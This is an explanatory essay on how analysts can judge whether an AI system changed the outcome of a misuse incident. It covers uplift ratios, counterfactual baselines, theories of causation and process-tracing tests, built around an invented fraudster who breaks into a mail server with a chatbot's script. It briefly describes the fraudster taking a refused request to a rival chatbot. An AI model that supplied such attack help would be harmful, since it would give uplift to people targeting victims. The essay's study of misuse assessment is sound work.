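# Judging whether AI changed the outcome of a misuse incident: process tracing, counterfactuals and uplift studies

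## What does it mean to say that AI changed an incident's outcome?

In an AI misuse incident, a person deliberately uses an AI system to try to cause harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Examples include computer network break-ins, fraud, propaganda campaigns and attempts to build weapons. AI companies publish some of the cases they find on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations using its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from state espionage to fake dating apps.

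Criminals broke into networks and defrauded strangers before chatbots existed, so an offender's use of one does not show that the harm depended on it. The AI may have made the harm possible, made it worse or faster, or made no difference. Process tracing, a method political scientists use to answer causal questions about single cases, tests rival explanations against evidence from within the case. Uplift studies are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Neither method is much use without a clear claim to test, and public reporting on AI misuse often does not state one.

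### Presence, use and necessity

In an invented case, a fraudster with little technical skill picks a small firm to attack and asks a chatbot to write a script. The fraudster runs the script against the firm's mail server, breaks in, and steals the firm's data within two days.

"AI was involved" in this theft could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is presence, which means that an AI system was somewhere around the event. For instance, the fraudster had a chatbot account and talked to the chatbot that week. Use is a stronger claim, which means that the AI's output was part of the chain of events leading to the outcome. Here, it would mean that the script run against the mail server came from the chatbot. Necessity is the strongest claim, which means that the theft would not have happened without the chatbot.

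One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. If the chatbot's script crashed and the fraudster got in with a password from another criminal, AI was present but not used in the break-in. If the script worked, but the fraudster could have found a free tool with one search that would have done the same job that evening, AI was used but not necessary.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, treats attacks by groups that use AI as attacks driven by AI. It counts 2,811 ransomware attacks (attacks that lock up a victim's files and demand payment) in 2023 and 2024, and attributes 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that use AI. That number is the sum of every attack listed for eight groups, the largest being LockBit and RansomHub, so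 it includes attacks whether or not AI had any part in them. The summary then says that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". At best the data show that AI was present in those attacks, while "drives" implies that AI was necessary to them, or something close to it.

Even the ransomware groups' use of AI was in doubt. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups. He objected that the paper offered no evidence that they used AI, and that the claim was untrue. MIT Sloan took the paper down. Siegel replied that a revision was under way, and that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it.

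Registers of AI incidents may have good reason to set a low bar for inclusion. The explanation for the label in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, begins with the "involvement of AI". Involvement is a sensible test for deciding which incidents to collect, but it covers both AI that was merely present and AI that was used, so such an entry is not a finding that AI was necessary to the outcome.

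OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* more clearly separates the claim that AI was used from the claim that it added capability. The company found people using its models while developing malicious tools and disabled their accounts, but it found no evidence that the models gave them "novel capabilities" beyond what they could have got from public sources. This is a company's judgement of its own product, so it seems fair to give it somewhat less weight. It also concerns only what the users were able to do. They may still have acted sooner, or against more victims, than they would have without the models, and whether that counts as a changed outcome depends on how the outcome is defined.

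### Fixing the outcome first

Lawyers use the "but for" test to decide whether a cause was necessary. Here, they would ask whether the theft would have happened but for the chatbot. The statisticians Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, point out that even stating the question requires choices about how to define both the cause and the outcome. If a patient falls ill after taking a high dose of a drug for three years, the cause in question could be taking the drug at all, taking the high dose rather than a lower one, or taking it for three years rather than two. Their extreme example for the outcome is death. Everyone dies eventually, so one can only ask whether, but for some exposure, a person would have avoided dying by a certain date or in a certain way.

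A badly protected mail server may be in nearly the same position. If enough people are looking for such servers, one of them will eventually get in, so the firm would have lost its data at some point even without the chatbot. The chatbot may still have been necessary for the firm to lose the data that week, or to that person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) retells an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Rain in December delays a forest fire, so the forest burns in February instead of January. By common sense, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Similarly, an AI system that brings a theft forward by a month causes it to happen early, which is a real and sometimes costly effect, but does not cause the firm to become a victim.

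Criminologists faced this problem earlier with the internet. In *What are Cybercrimes?* (winter 2004–05), David Wall proposed an "elimination test", which involves imagining a crime without the internet and looking at what remains. Some offences persist because the offenders go back to other means of communication. Others, such as global frauds, continue but are less common and reach fewer countries. Spam and similar offences disappear. Wall renamed this the "transformation test" in *Policing Cybercrimes* (2007).

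If we apply Wall's classification to AI instead of the internet, AI may have been used but unnecessary, necessary for the scale of the harm, or necessary for the harm to occur at all. However, Wall was classifying types of crime, not individual incidents. Without AI, there might be less fraud overall even though one particular fraud would have happened exactly as it did.

For the invented mail-server theft, at least four outcomes are worth keeping apart.

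| Outcome | What necessity means here | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster steals data from the firm at some point | Without the chatbot, this fraudster would never have got in | The fraudster would have found a ready-made tool a month later |
| The theft takes no more than two days | Without the chatbot, it would have taken longer | The ready-made tool was one search away |
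| The fraudster takes all the data, not just part of it | Without the chatbot, some of it would have stayed out of reach | Everything sat in one unprotected folder |
| The firm notices nothing until the data is gone | Without the chatbot, the firm would have noticed in time | Nobody at the firm was watching the server |

Suppose that without the chatbot, the fraudster would have needed three weeks, and the firm would have noticed and cut the connection halfway through. Then the chatbot was necessary for the theft to be as severe as it was, but not for the theft to happen. A report that gives only a yes or no on whether AI changed the outcome leaves out this distinction.

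Detection depends partly on luck, so it is useful to have a weaker claim alongside "AI was necessary for the outcome", namely that AI changed the odds. The philosopher David Lewis allowed for such causes by saying that an event depends on an earlier one if its chance would have been much lower without the earlier one. If the chatbot cut the fraudster's risk of discovery from 60% to 20%, it changed something that matters to the firm, even though nobody can say that the firm would have caught the fraudster without the chatbot.

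An outcome can also be defined too narrowly. If the outcome is this exact theft, by these commands, at this minute, the chatbot becomes necessary almost by definition, and so do trivial details of the fraudster's day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poison that works more slowly on a full stomach. If "the death" means death at that time and in that manner, the victim's dinner becomes one of its causes.

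An analyst who picks the outcome after examining what the AI did can nearly always find one description of the event under which the AI was necessary and another under which it was not. The remedy is to pick an outcome, such as the loss the firm suffered, for reasons unrelated to AI and to write it down before examining the AI's role.

### Uplift as a comparison

Necessity is a yes-or-no matter. Uplift is a quantity: the difference AI makes to what a person achieves, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the situation without the AI, which might mean a search engine, a human helper or a different model, and choosing it is a problem in its own right. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, take conventional tools as the baseline. For them, harmful capability uplift is the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what those tools already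 allow, and they measure it as a ratio:

U = performance of the person with AI ÷ performance of the person without AI

A value of 1 means no gain, and a value of 5 means the person does five times as well with AI. When the person could achieve nothing unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

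*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same form to attacks, dividing the expected probability of success with AI by the baseline probability. If the fraudster had a 10% chance of getting into the mail server with a search engine and a 30% chance with the chatbot, the uplift is 3. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% also gives 3 but matters far less to the firm, so the ratio should be reported with both probabilities. It should also be reported with what the baseline was, because the same script could be a large uplift over a search engine and none over a rival chatbot.

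Anthropic defines uplift slightly differently, as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The company looks for this in speed, scale and depth. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. If the chatbot tripled the fraudster's chances of success but the firm happened to stop the fraud that morning, AI increased the fraudster's ability but added little or no harm.

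A high uplift also doesn't establish that AI was necessary for a break-in to succeed. If 30% of attempts succeed with AI and 10% without it, anywhere from none to a third of the successful AI-assisted break-ins would have succeeded anyway, and we can't tell from the ratio how many or which ones.

### One theft and the average over many

In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio use the suit to distinguish a general question (can Lipitor cause diabetes?) from a specific one (did it cause this woman's diabetes?). The plaintiffs had to establish both claims. The court held that they had not established the general claim for the lower doses, but left it open for the highest dose. It also held that they could not establish the specific claim for the two women in the test cases.

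A doctor who forecasts whether a patient will develop diabetes is uncertain about an event. The specific question in the lawsuit involved a different kind of uncertainty. Nobody doubted that the woman had taken the drug and had the disease, but they didn't know whether the drug had caused it, because no one could observe what would have happened without the drug. An investigator with perfect records of the chatbot's script and of the theft would likewise be unable to observe what would have happened without the script.

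Experiments address the general question of whether AI changes outcomes. For instance, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues at the research organisation RAND applied the uplift study to cyberattacks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). Comparing a group with AI to a group without it gives an average effect. *Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates that quite different patterns of individual effects can produce the same average.

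In a hypothetical group of 100 fraudsters, 10 would succeed without a chatbot and 30 would succeed with one. One possibility is that the same 10 succeed either way and the chatbot turns 20 failures into successes. Another is that it turns 30 failures into successes but causes the 10 who would have succeeded alone to fail, for example by steering them to a method that doesn't work. The average effect is 20 additional successes per 100 fraudsters in both cases. But for a randomly chosen fraudster who succeeded with the chatbot, the probability that the chatbot was necessary is two in three in the first case and 100% in the second.

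AI's effect in a single case can even be the opposite of its average effect. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give the example of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi service in San Francisco. According to a September 2023 report, Cruise taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, another car knocked a pedestrian into a Cruise taxi, which stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Lehner and Yeo reason that a human driver would not have done that. The AI therefore made one accident worse while apparently reducing injuries overall. Similarly, a finding that chatbots give fraudsters little help on average would not show that the chatbot made no difference in the mail-server case.

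### Who needs the answer, and what mistakes cost

Investigators have long inferred an attacker's identity partly from the skill an attack shows. Anthropic now reports that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If the chatbot was necessary for the mail-server theft, police looking for an experienced intruder are looking for the wrong person.

AI companies have written uplift into their safety rules. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its danger threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The evaluators criticize the framework for not defining how much uplift counts as material.

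Lawmakers have drawn similar lines. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines "catastrophic risk" to exclude information that people can get in substantially similar form from other public sources. The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. In the European Union, a voluntary code has AI providers report the chain of events behind a serious incident and the available evidence of the model's involvement, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. Courts face the question when a victim seeks damages, and they apply their own legal standards.

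Blaming a tool that made no difference can lead to the wrong fixes. A firm that blames its loss on a chatbot may leave the weak password on its mail server unchanged, and limits on the chatbot would then burden lawful users without stopping the next thief. TechRadar drew a similar lesson from the MIT affair, warning that overstating the malicious use of AI can distort priorities.

If investigators wrongly conclude that an AI tool made no difference, the next fraudster can get the same help from it. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this the worse error in safety research, because missing a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm. Their argument is persuasive when a company is deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. It is weaker for a stolen mailbox, where the possible loss is limited, and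 very weak in court, where a particular defendant bears the harm of a false alarm.

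## How can analysts work out what would have happened without the AI?

Nobody can rerun the mail-server theft without the chatbot. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who can't experiment have only two ways to check a suspected cause. They can compare the case with real cases that lacked the cause, or they can imagine this case without it and argue about what would have followed. Fearon calculates degrees of freedom, a measure of how much evidence is left for testing an explanation, as the number of cases minus the number of suspected causes minus one. For one theft with one suspected cause, the chatbot, the result is minus one, which is too low for a statistical test.

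In the counterfactual method, the analyst specifies the outcome, imagines the incident without the AI, changes as little else as possible, and asks what the person would have done next. The last step is usually the hardest, because people who lose one tool tend to look for another.

In this example, the outcome is that the fraudster steals the firm's data within a week of choosing the firm. Suppose police also seize the fraudster's laptop and learn that, before turning to the chatbot, the fraudster searched the web and downloaded a free tool from the first page of results. The tool stopped with an error message, and the fraudster gave up after two evenings. The fraudster also has an account with a second chatbot and $300 to spend. A month earlier, when the first chatbot refused a different request, the fraudster took it to the second one within ten minutes.

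### Removing the chatbot

For David Lewis, the theft depends on the chatbot's answer if the theft would not have happened without it. To decide whether that is true, Lewis compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim is true if some world with neither the answer nor the theft is closer to the real world than any world with the theft but not the answer.

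Lewis keeps the past as it was until just before the change. The fraudster is still at the keyboard, as determined as ever, and has already typed the question, but no answer arrives. Philosophers call it backtracking to reason instead that a fraudster who got no script must never have asked for one, so they can't have been interested in this firm, so they wouldn't have robbed it. Backtracking changes the fraudster's motives to explain the missing answer, and then treats the effects of those motives as effects of the chatbot.

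What would have happened without the AI's answer can depend a good deal on why the answer is missing. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, asks what breakfast would have been if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If the children had finished the oatmeal, there would still have been bread, but if nobody had gone to the shop, there would probably have been no bread either. Virmajoki's solution is to imagine removing only the oatmeal. For the theft, that means one chatbot withholding one answer while the second chatbot stays available. A world without AI would also lack the second chatbot, just as a kitchen nobody had shopped for would probably also lack bread.

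### Five baselines for one theft

With the same laptop and the same fraudster, five baselines give quite different results.

| Baseline | What the fraudster would probably have done | Was the chatbot necessary for a theft within the week? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | Gone back to the free tool, then perhaps looked for someone to pay | Probably, unless they would have paid someone |
| Web search only, with no human help | Gone back to the free tool and met the same error | Very probably |
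| A different AI model | Put the request to the second chatbot | Only if the second chatbot would have refused or failed |
| A hired human | Paid someone to break in | No, if $300 would have bought competent help in time |
| The same model refusing | Gone to the second chatbot, as they did a month earlier | Probably not, if the second chatbot would have helped |

For a finding about this incident, the refusal is the best baseline because it changes the least and leaves the fraudster free to do whatever they would really have done. The other four suit broader questions. A lawmaker who wants to know how language models as a whole have affected crime would need the first. The hired human helps in estimating what the chatbot's help was worth. It may have saved the fraudster $300, a few days, and the risk of an accomplice who tells someone.

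Published work uses several of these without always specifying which. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares a world where attackers make no significant use of AI, or get no significant benefit from it, with one where every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. This gives an estimate for a whole type of attack, such as ransomware against small companies, but tells us little about one chatbot's part in one break-in. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uplift studies on weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model with web searches, explicitly or implicitly. It adds that comparing a new model with other available ones could be valuable when a company is deciding whether to release it.

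That last baseline has a serious flaw. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that total risk could grow exponentially if each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the models already available. If five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by a quarter over the previous model, that chance roughly triples, though no single release looks alarming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that developers use different baselines, which makes the growth harder to see.

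The same flaw affects single incidents. If both chatbots would have written the script, each company can truthfully say that its own product made no difference, even though the theft might not have happened if neither had been available. An analyst who uses a rival model as the baseline should therefore also report the result for a baseline with no AI.

### Rules for a credible counterfactual

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, takes seriously the historian E. H. Carr's complaint that what-if history is a parlour game, because people do build "counterfactuals of convenience" that suit what they already believe. An AI company defending its product and a security firm selling protection against AI would both be tempted to build them. In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for telling credible counterfactuals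 from convenient ones.

Their first criterion is that the analyst should specify what changes and what is supposed to follow. Levy's example is the claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived June 1914. This claim is vague because Austria-Hungary might have responded differently depending on whether the assassin missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never tried. "Without AI" is just as vague until the analyst picks a baseline.

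The second is that the assumptions must be consistent with each other and with the imagined change. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railroads, and assumed that the car would have come earlier. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that any technology good enough for early cars would have been good enough for railroads. Fearon calls this consistency "cotenability", a word he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A valid objection has to be that the imagined change would have brought other changes that affected the outcome, not that it could never have happened.

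By this standard, a counterfactual with no AI of any kind is much harder to defend than one in which the AI refused. Without language models, the web of 2026 would have different search engines and perhaps busier help forums, where a stranger might have explained the fraudster's error message. An analyst can't remove all AI and assume everything else online stays the same. Fearon expects small causes, such as a single decision, to meet the standard more easily than big ones, such as nationalism.

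Third, the imagined change should contradict as few established facts as possible. Levy adds that the best changes to imagine are events that were likely at the time. A refusal fits this rule, since the same chatbot had refused the same person a month before. Virmajoki doesn't think the rule is universal, because a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause. But far-fetched changes are hard to judge without similar cases to compare them with, so the rule is at least useful in practice.

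The remaining three criteria apply to the general principles that connect the change to the outcome. These principles should fit established theory, fit established statistics, and hold in cases beyond the one that prompted them. Suppose an analyst argues that the fraudster would have given up because novices who fail twice with a tool rarely try a third time. That principle supports the argument only if it is also true of other novices. Levy relaxes the statistical criterion because international relations has few reliable statistics and analysts can use other evidence instead. Research on AI misuse also has few reliable statistics.

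Levy's version of the list adds a preference for short chains of events. A story made of fairly likely steps can sound likely even when the whole chain is not. If the fraudster had an 80% chance of returning to the free tool, then a 50% chance of getting it to run, then a 70% chance of using it by the end of the week, the whole route had a 28% chance.

Levy also asks analysts to look for events that would have put history back on its old course. Many people blamed American escalation in Vietnam partly on a 1965 attack on the US base at Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because if you miss one, another comes along. Similarly, a determined fraudster without one chatbot may use another. The firm with the badly protected server may be robbed by a different thief, which is one reason to specify the thief when defining the outcome.

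Finally, Levy wants each counterfactual tested against its rivals. An analyst who thinks the fraudster would have given up has to consider, on the same evidence, whether the fraudster would have asked the second chatbot instead. This helps against hindsight bias, the tendency to see whatever happened as inevitable. Lehner and Yeo describe a related problem among experts, who overestimate how well they would have done without AI. They cite a malpractice suit over a missed cancer, in which the defence argued that doctors could have made the correct reading only once they knew where the cancer was. The patient's side still won more than $800,000. A security expert who finds the free tool easy to repair may similarly underestimate how hard the repair was for a novice.

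### Where the "but for" test fails

Even a perfect counterfactual can mislead analysts about whether the chatbot caused the theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one difficulty with two assassins aiming at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds fire. The second would have killed the dictator if the first had not, so under the "but for" test the first assassin did not cause the death, even though he fired the fatal shot. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts before a waiting substitute can. The same problem arises when a chatbot writes a script for a thief who could have found an equally good tool with one search.

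In overdetermination, two causes both take effect and either would have been enough alone. If the fraudster had launched the chatbot's script and a working free tool at the same moment, and both had opened the server, removing just one of them would not have prevented the theft. Under the test, neither would count as a cause, so the theft would have no cause.

Joint causes raise a different problem. Suppose the script worked only with a password that the fraudster had bought. The script and the password then both pass the test, because the theft would have failed if either had been missing. Fearon points out that ranking two causes requires two imagined cases, one with only the first cause and one with only the second. Here neither case ends in a theft, so neither cause ranks higher. If the fraudster had instead assembled the script from three sources, any two of which would have been enough,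 none of the three would pass the test.

The "but for" test also counts too many things as causes. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and the history of the world might have been different. By that reasoning, her nose could count as a cause of the First World War. One of Fearon's answers is that a cause should make the outcome distinctly more likely than the alternatives, and her nose made that war no more likely than countless other histories. The fraudster's purchase of a laptop likewise passes the test but explains little about the fraud.

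Lewis dealt with pre-emption by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin, and the dictator's death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has stood down. This works less well for the theft, because the substitute was still available after the chatbot had written its script. If the script had crashed, the fraudster could have looked for another tool the next evening and still finished within the week.

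### Three repairs

Three other definitions don't require the outcome to depend on the cause in every case. To see how they work, suppose instead that the fraudster never searched the web, but would have done so if the chatbot had refused. They would then have found the same answer on the first page of results, in a form they could have used.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed the first in 1965. When investigators blame a house fire on a short circuit, they mean that it completed a set of conditions, including flammable material nearby, which together were enough to burn the house down. A short circuit isn't always enough by itself, and something else could have caused the fire. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The chatbot's answer was an INUS condition of the theft because it was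 enough when combined with a badly protected server and a willing fraudster, and those two would not have been enough without it. The web page shows only that another set of conditions could also have led to the theft.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. In the case of the unread web page, the chatbot's answer counts as a cause but the page does not, because the fraudster never opened it and so the conditions for committing the fraud through a web search were not all present.

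The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causation with equations, and Halpern simplified the definition in 2015. In the fraud example, A = 1 if the chatbot answers, S = 1 if the fraudster uses the web page, and T = 1 if the theft happens.

S = 1 − A (the fraudster searches only if the chatbot doesn't answer)

T = 1 if A = 1 or S = 1

In the actual case, the chatbot answered (A = 1), the fraudster did not search (S = 0) and the theft happened (T = 1). The "but for" test sets A to 0, which makes S equal 1, so T stays at 1 and the chatbot seems irrelevant. Halpern's version lets the analyst change the suspected cause while holding other facts as they actually were. If the analyst sets A to 0 but holds S at 0, because the fraudster did not actually search, T becomes 0, so the chatbot's answer was an actual cause of the theft.

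The definitions give different answers if the fraudster runs the chatbot's script and the web page's script together and either would have been enough. Neither script is a cause under Mackie's definition, which requires that no rival sufficient set be present, but both are causes under Wright's, which has no such requirement. Halpern's 2015 definition makes the pair the cause and each script a part of it, while under the earlier Halpern and Pearl definition each script was a cause by itself.

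The repairs are careful ways of confirming that the AI was used, but none of them establishes that it was necessary. In the example with the unread web page, the chatbot's answer caused the theft, but the theft would have happened anyway. An incident report that gives only one of these facts will mislead some readers.

Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy sophisticated counterfactual accounts use to handle overdetermination and pre-emption gives wrong results in other cases, such as switches. Suppose the firm has two equally weak servers holding the same data, and the chatbot advises the fraudster to try the first, when they would otherwise have tried the second. The equations are the same as before, with "tries the second server" in place of "searches the web", so the advice counts as a cause of the theft, although most people would say it only changed which server was attacked.

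### "The information was public anyway"

Companies and commentators often respond to a case of misuse by saying that the information was public anyway. They may be right that the AI wasn't necessary, but this doesn't show that it wasn't used. A fraudster who follows a chatbot's script has used the chatbot, even if the same lines appear on many web pages.

The argument that the AI wasn't necessary because the information was already available also assumes that this person would have found the information, understood it, and got it to work in time. People often leave out this assumption. The fraudster whose laptop was seized had found the tool without any AI, but an error message stopped them. If the chatbot corrected the error, it supplied what they were missing, even if someone had explained the same correction on a forum years ago.

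*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a model whose weights anyone can download adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those alternatives. For a single incident, "accessible" has to mean accessible to the person who did it. A fraudster may be unable to use instructions that an engineer could piece together from a dozen technical pages.

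The best case for the argument that I would expect a sceptic to make comes from terrorism research.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, point out that terrorists have for years been able to scout targets from a laptop using existing data and commercial tools. They conclude that AI has so far made such research more efficient without giving terrorists new capabilities. The evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. Only one of the 28 studies in a systematic review on AI and terrorism dealt with the benefits of easier access to information, and only in passing. Efficiency can also decide whether a plan with a deadline succeeds, such as a theft that must happen within the week.

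Glazzard and his colleagues also observe that chemical, biological and radiological weapons still take a great deal of skill to make and use. Al-Qa'ida invested heavily in them in the 1990s and early 2000s and never demonstrated a serious capability. Where published information isn't enough, a chatbot adds little by repeating it but could add a lot by helping a person understand it and correct their mistakes.

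The argument that someone could have managed without the AI holds when they demonstrably had both the source and the skill. If a fraudster's laptop contained a saved web page with the same instructions, and records of the same tool working against another firm earlier, the chatbot probably saved them an evening. The conversation is often informative too. Someone who asks for a script and runs it unchanged may have wanted only convenience, but someone who comes back eleven times with error messages needed help to make it work.

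### Evidence about substitutes

Most of these judgements come down to what else the person could and would have used. Investigators can look for five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests they would have managed anyway | Suggests they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier searches | They had found a usable source and saved it | They had searched for days and found nothing they could use |
| Skills | They had got similar tools to work before | They needed the chatbot to explain basic errors |
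| Money | They had paid for criminal help before and could afford it again | They could not afford the going price |
| Contacts | They knew someone able and willing to help | They had asked around and nobody would |
| Persistence after a refusal | They took the request elsewhere within minutes | They dropped the plan for weeks |

Money and contacts show only that the fraudster could have obtained a substitute for the AI. Having $300 doesn't show that the fraudster would have spent it or trusted a stranger with the plan. Skills and earlier searches are more informative, because they relate directly to the step where the fraudster got stuck.

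Persistence after a refusal is often the most telling evidence, because it comes close to Fearon's other strategy, finding a real case without the cause. A month before the theft, the same person asked the same chatbot for help, was refused, and was using its rival ten minutes later. But the earlier request was different, and the rival might have refused to help with a break-in. Investigators could test this by giving the fraudster's request to the version of the rival that was available the week of the theft, if its developer still has it.

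## How do process-tracing tests choose between rival explanations?

An analyst who imagines the theft without the chatbot usually comes up with several possible stories. The fraudster might have used the second chatbot, paid someone for help, or given up. In process tracing, the analyst checks these stories against the evidence left by the real events, such as files, messages, payments and timestamps.

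Political scientists often use process tracing for events that happen only once, such as a revolution or the outbreak of a war. Alexander George wrote about the method from 1979 onwards, later with Timothy McKeown and Andrew Bennett. Stephen Van Evera set out its main tests in a 1997 guide for students, and Bennett then sorted them by what passing and failing each one proves. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) built a teaching framework on this work because he thought scholars often invoked the method without applying it rigorously.

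Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, explains that every test combines a fact from the case with a generalization from outside it. Suppose the fraudster's laptop ran the script at 9:40 p.m. and the mail server recorded the intrusion at 9:41. The two times are evidence that the script caused the intrusion only because we know such scripts act within minutes. If the generalization is wrong, the conclusion can be wrong even when every fact is right. The safest generalizations are close to truisms, and Mahoney finds that they are easiest to find for events close together in time.

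### The four tests

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker |
| Hoop | Still possible, but unproven | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with all rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

A hoop test is a requirement that an explanation must meet. BetterEvaluation, a reference site on evaluation methods, gives the example that a cause must come before its effect. If the fraudster first asked the chatbot for a script the day after the theft, the chatbot's script did not cause the theft. If they asked the day before, the script remains a possible cause, but many other explanations also remain possible. Van Evera described a theory that has passed a hoop test as still "in limbo".

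The smoking-gun test is named after a suspect whom the police find holding a smoking gun. A suspect without a gun may have thrown it away, so failing this test weakens an explanation much less than passing it strengthens it. A straw-in-the-wind test favors one explanation but isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and rule out its rivals, but Bennett notes that single tests rarely do this in social science. Analysts more often do it by combining several weaker tests.

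### Silver Blaze

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a story in which Sherlock Holmes investigates the disappearance of a racehorse and the death of its trainer, John Straker. The suspects are the hypotheses, and the clues are the evidence. The suspects include Straker himself, the horse, and Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable seeking inside information about a race.

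Straker's pocket held a bill for expensive women's clothes that his wife knew nothing about. He may have bought the clothes for another woman and run short of money, which would have given him a motive to make the horse lose. On the night the horse vanished, the dog at the stable did nothing, which suggests the dog knew the visitor. Collier counts both clues as straws in the wind, because Straker could have had an innocent reason for the bill and the dog could have slept through a stranger's visit.

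Simpson passes one hoop test because he was carrying a possible murder weapon. The main evidence in his favour is a dish of curried mutton, which someone used to hide the opium that drugged the stable boy. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry. It is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that events began in the household, and Collier also treats it as a failed hoop test for the hypothesis that Simpson killed Straker. That second inference seems a little hasty, because the curry shows that Simpson did not drug the boy, but he could still have met Straker later that night and killed him. The test eliminates Simpson only if whoever arranged the drugging also caused the death.

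Straker also fails a hoop test, since he could not have hit his own head hard enough to shatter it, which leaves the horse as the remaining suspect. The evidence against the horse is a few straws in the wind. One of them, an unusual surgical knife found with Straker, might count as a smoking gun for his plan to injure the animal. Matches and a candle suggest that he approached the horse in the dark, and that the light and a prick of the knife frightened it into kicking him.

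Some lame sheep nearby add a little more support. Their injuries played no part in Straker's death, but they make sense if he had been practising on them with the knife. Collier calls this an auxiliary outcome, meaning a side effect that the explanation predicts. The unusual form of the death is also a clue, because few human attackers could have struck such a blow. Wang (2026) argues more generally that the features of an outcome can help analysts evaluate claims about its cause.

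Holmes identifies the horse mostly by eliminating everyone else, which works only if the list of suspects is complete. He can also be too sure of his assumptions. In another story he insists that no figure could express the odds against two events being a coincidence, but they turn out to be only loosely connected, and Watson, who had called it a coincidence, was nearer the truth. In a real break-in, the fraudster may also have had an option nobody thought to list.

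### Hard hoops and easy smoking guns

According to Mahoney, how much passing a hoop test strengthens an explanation, and how much failing a smoking-gun test weakens it, depends on how common the evidence is. Methodologists used to hold that both effects were small.

He takes an example from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who argued in 1989 that women in the Indian state of Kerala had relatively high status. If they did, female literacy and survival should have been relatively good there. Kerala did well on both measures, while India as a whole did badly. Most Indian states would have failed this hoop test, so passing it strongly supported the claim about Kerala. By contrast, a test that requires the fraudster to have had an internet connection is one that nearly everyone passes, so passing it adds almost no support.

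Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala ate too few calories. Widespread severe undernutrition would have been smoking-gun evidence that they did, and it was common in India and other poor countries. Kerala had comparatively little of it, which counted heavily against the hypothesis because true hypotheses of this kind would often pass that test.

To test whether one event was necessary for another, Mahoney looks for an intermediate event. If the cause was necessary for the intermediate event, and the intermediate event was necessary for the outcome, then the cause was necessary for the outcome. Barrington Moore reasoned this way about the English enclosures of 1760 to 1832, which broke up smallholding villages. Moore held that the English peasantry would have persisted without the enclosures, and that parliamentary democracy could not have developed alongside a powerful traditional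 peasantry. If both claims are right, the enclosures were necessary for English democracy.

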